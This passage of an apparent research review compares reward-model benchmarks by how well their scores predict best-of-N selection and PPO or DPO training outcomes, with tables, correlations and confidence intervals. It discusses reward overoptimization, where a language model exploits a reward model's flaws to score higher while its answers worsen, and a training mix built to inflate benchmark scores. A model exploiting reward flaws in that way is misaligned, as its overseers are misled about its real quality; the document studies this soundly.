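| RewardBench 2 | Mostly four responses | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | Pairs | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, correctness | Sampled answers | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human votes | Pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Across all 17 reward models, every test appears to predict selection very well, because every test scores the three weak models low. Among the other 14, RewardBench 2 predicts selection better than the original RewardBench, but two tests made entirely of pairs, RM-Bench and PPE's human votes, predict it better than either.

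Most of RewardBench 2's advantage over RewardBench comes from two reward models trained only on the Skywork preference mix, a dataset designed to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. They scored 87.1% and 88.3% on the original RewardBench, higher than any of the nine matched reward models described below, but their best-of-16 results, 49.2% and 50.0%, were among the lowest of the 14 models. Without these two, the correlation is 0.80 for RewardBench and 0.86 for RewardBench 2. This suggests that the new prompts contributed at least as much to the advantage as the extra wrong answers did, since a dataset tuned to old benchmarks would raise scores less on new prompts in either format.

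These comparisons are rough because they cover only 14 reward models, many of which share a base model or training data. With 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.18 to 0.88. PPE's correctness half also has an advantage, because two of the tests it draws on, MATH and IFEval, are among the seven that produced the best-of-16 results. The order of the five tests could change with more reward models, but nothing in the table suggests that a benchmark needs four responses per item to predict selection well.

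### The same answers scored both ways

Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimizing a language model against the reward model, while RewardBench scores correlate only weakly. They tested best-of-N sampling and PPO, using reward models trained on different amounts of data. RewardBench's correct mathematics solutions were also human-written and shorter, so, as with RewardBench 2, the format wasn't the only difference.

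*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same team, later separated the two explanations. It compared 16 designs for a mathematics test, using 14 existing reward models. Several designs differ only in the number of wrong answers, and others use the same answers with one of two scoring rules. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of the format in this literature.

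The study asks how well each design predicts overoptimization, which is what happens when a language model earns ever higher scores from a reward model while its answers stop improving or get worse. Suppose the number of answers in best-of-N sampling increases. Let $f(x)$ be the true quality of the selected answers and $g(x)$ the quality according to the reward model, where $x$ measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the language model's usual output. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the two curves, relative to the area under the true one:

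$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

$k$ is the largest shift in the experiment, which corresponds to picking one of 1,024 answers. A $\gamma$ near 0 means the reward model's scores track true quality closely. Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scored answers, so a small test that predicted it would save a lot of computation.

The table shows the squared correlation between test scores and $\gamma$ for two language models, using final-answer accuracy as the measure of true quality. All the wrong answers come from randomly selected models.

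| Correct and wrong answers per item | Scoring rule | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 3 | All-or-nothing | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 and 9 | All-or-nothing | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 9 | Pairwise average | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 and 3 | All-or-nothing | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 and 3 | Pairwise average | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Increasing the number of wrong answers from one to nine and averaging the comparisons raises the squared correlation by only 0.03 or 0.04. Scoring the same nine comparisons under the all-or-nothing rule adds another 0.08 for one language model and 0.17 for the other. In this experiment, then, changing the scoring rule raised the squared correlation more than adding wrong answers did.

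This result favours best-of-k items, and it makes sense for selection. $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N sampling, which the all-or-nothing rule resembles.

This evidence has limits. The squared correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so all-or-nothing scores might fit a line better without ranking the reward models any better. The test items and the answers behind $\gamma$ also come from the same 500 mathematics problems. With 14 reward models, the 95% interval for the 0.85 in the table runs from about 0.60 to 0.95. The difference between the two rules is more precise than either figure alone, because both rules use the same items and reward models.

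The source of the answers had a far larger effect than either the scoring rule or the number of wrong answers. RewardBench pairs human-written correct solutions with wrong ones from an unaligned GPT-4, which gave a squared correlation of 0.03 for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. Pairing correct solutions rewritten by GPT-4o with wrong ones from a random model raised it to 0.82.

A design with three wrong answers from different models reached 0.92, but one with three style variations of a single GPT-4o response as its wrong answers reached only 0.21. Including more wrong answers therefore didn't compensate for a poor source.

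### Predicting the results of training

The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker and suggests a different conclusion. Malik and colleagues used the 17 reward models from the earlier table to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3.

The reward models fall into three groups. Nine were matched to the training, meaning their base model came from the same Tulu lineage as the language model and their preference data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. Three more were matched but deliberately weak. The other five were mismatched because they had either a Llama Instruct base or only Skywork preference data.

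| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three matched but weak | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five mismatched | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark corresponded to a difference of about 1 point in training results, and not in the expected direction. The best training result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark, the second-lowest score of the nine. The correlation between benchmark scores and training results is about −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with only nine models.

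The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 17, 72.6, was mismatched. It also gave the best result in best-of-16 selection, but PPO with it raised the language model's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. PPO with one of the weak reward models, which scored 41.4 on the benchmark, reached 56.4. Malik and colleagues tried the mismatched models again with a smaller penalty for moving away from the original language model, and the gap remained.

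The three reward models that seriously harmed the language model had the lowest scores on the benchmark. The one that scored 6.1 reduced the language model's average to 38.0. But the original RewardBench also gave these three its lowest scores, and it gave all five mismatched reward models higher scores than any matched one. A developer could not have detected the mismatch from either format, because it depends on which language model the reward model trains, and no benchmark score contains that information.

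Part of the similarity among the nine may come from how the team reported results. For each reward model, it used the best intermediate checkpoint (a saved version of the language model) across several training settings. This is a fair way to find out what a reward model can achieve, but it hides differences in how soon quality starts to fall and how sensitive the training is to its settings. A benchmark might have predicted those differences.

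*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used human judgment to evaluate language models trained with different reward models. Nine popular reward models each scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring answer became the chosen response, and one at a random rank became the rejected response. Evan Frick's team then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices, and visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies without knowing which was which.

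After 12,190 votes, the copies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Copies trained with four of the nine reward models rated slightly lower than the untrained model, though the differences were within the error bars of about 10 points.

Simple pairwise accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings best. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall, and 0.80 when reward models were judged mainly by their weakest categories of prompt. The team suggests that training can exploit a weakness in any single category. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, so among these nine, the reward models that scored higher on it tended to produce worse models.

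Human votes naturally have an advantage in predicting other human votes, so comparing metrics within PPE's correctness half, where they all come from the same sampled answers, is more informative. In that half, pairwise accuracy and a related measure, the area under the ROC curve (roughly, the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one), predicted the ratings better than the three numbers from the best-of-K curve did.

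This result conflicts with the one from the overoptimization study. With the content held nearly constant, measures that give credit for each comparison did better than measures that depend on the top pick. This is somewhat surprising, since the top pick was one of the two responses in every DPO pair.

InternLM2-7B-Reward's best-of-K curve fell sharply on Claude 3 Haiku's answers, yet the language model trained with it ranked third of nine. The larger InternLM2-20B-Reward had a higher pairwise accuracy on the sampled answers (63% to 60%) but produced a worse language model, so pairwise accuracy wasn't a reliable guide to individual reward models either.

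Nine reward models are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.22 to 0.95, and the team compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, so the best result is probably due partly to luck. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, which gives the language model less opportunity to find and exploit answers that the reward model overrates. The paper suggests that best-of-K measures might be more useful for algorithms with a higher risk of overoptimization.

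PPO is such an algorithm, and the overoptimization study gives some evidence on it. Kim and colleagues found that all-or-nothing scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results but less well with PPO results. One design had a squared correlation of nearly 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while the best designs for PPO exceeded 0.83. They attribute this to PPO needing a stable learning signal more than a strict ranking, which fits the example of reward models A and B.

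When the team extended its work to code and safety, it used three correct and three wrong answers per item and averaged the pairwise comparisons. For nine reward models, this design predicted best-of-16 results in code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, its rank correlation was above 0.6, but a linear fit wasn't statistically significant.

Wen and colleagues showed that more responses per prompt improve prediction, but they still found only a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the quality of the resulting language model. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality.

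### How to isolate the effect of the format

Newer work reports both kinds of score but doesn't settle which one better predicts performance in use. On a video benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that IXC-2.5-Reward beat Skywork-VL-Reward at picking the best response, 48.7% to 46.7%, while Skywork-VL-Reward was slightly ahead on pairs, 74.4% to 74.0%. With 495 items, each best-response score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the reversal could be noise. Even if it is real, someone would have to use both reward models to find out which score was the better predictor.

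A convincing experiment would score the same responses in both formats and compare each with the same downstream results. For best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues have already done the expensive part, because they have RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. From the saved scores on each four-response item, a tester could calculate three results per reward model:

- accuracy on pairs, with one distractor drawn at random from each item
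- the pairwise average over all three distractors
- all-or-nothing accuracy

If the pairwise average predicted selection performance better than single pairs did, the improvement would come from the extra comparisons. Any improvement from replacing the pairwise average with all-or-nothing accuracy would come from the scoring rule.

Showing which score better predicts performance in use takes many reward models, because both scores and the performance results would be highly correlated with one another. Suppose all-or-nothing accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results, the pairwise average had 0.84, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.98 with each other. The difference between 0.87 and 0.84 would be about three standard errors with 113 reward models, but only about one with 14, too little to distinguish from chance.

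The tester should also repeat the analysis on only the better half of the reward models, since a format that only identifies the worst ones isn't much use to a developer. Rank correlations would show whether a format's advantage comes from ordering the models more accurately or just from a more linear relationship between test scores and performance in use. The tester could account for the work of checking answers by comparing pairs on all the prompts with four-response items on half of them, which uses the same number of responses.

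Testing whether the format predicts performance in training would require new experiments. The results for the nine matched reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, and repeated runs with the same reward model might vary by as much. A tester would have to train several copies of the language model with each reward model, keep the settings fixed and choose tasks that leave the language model more room to improve. The reward models would also have to be matched to the language model, because a mismatch would hide any effect of the format.
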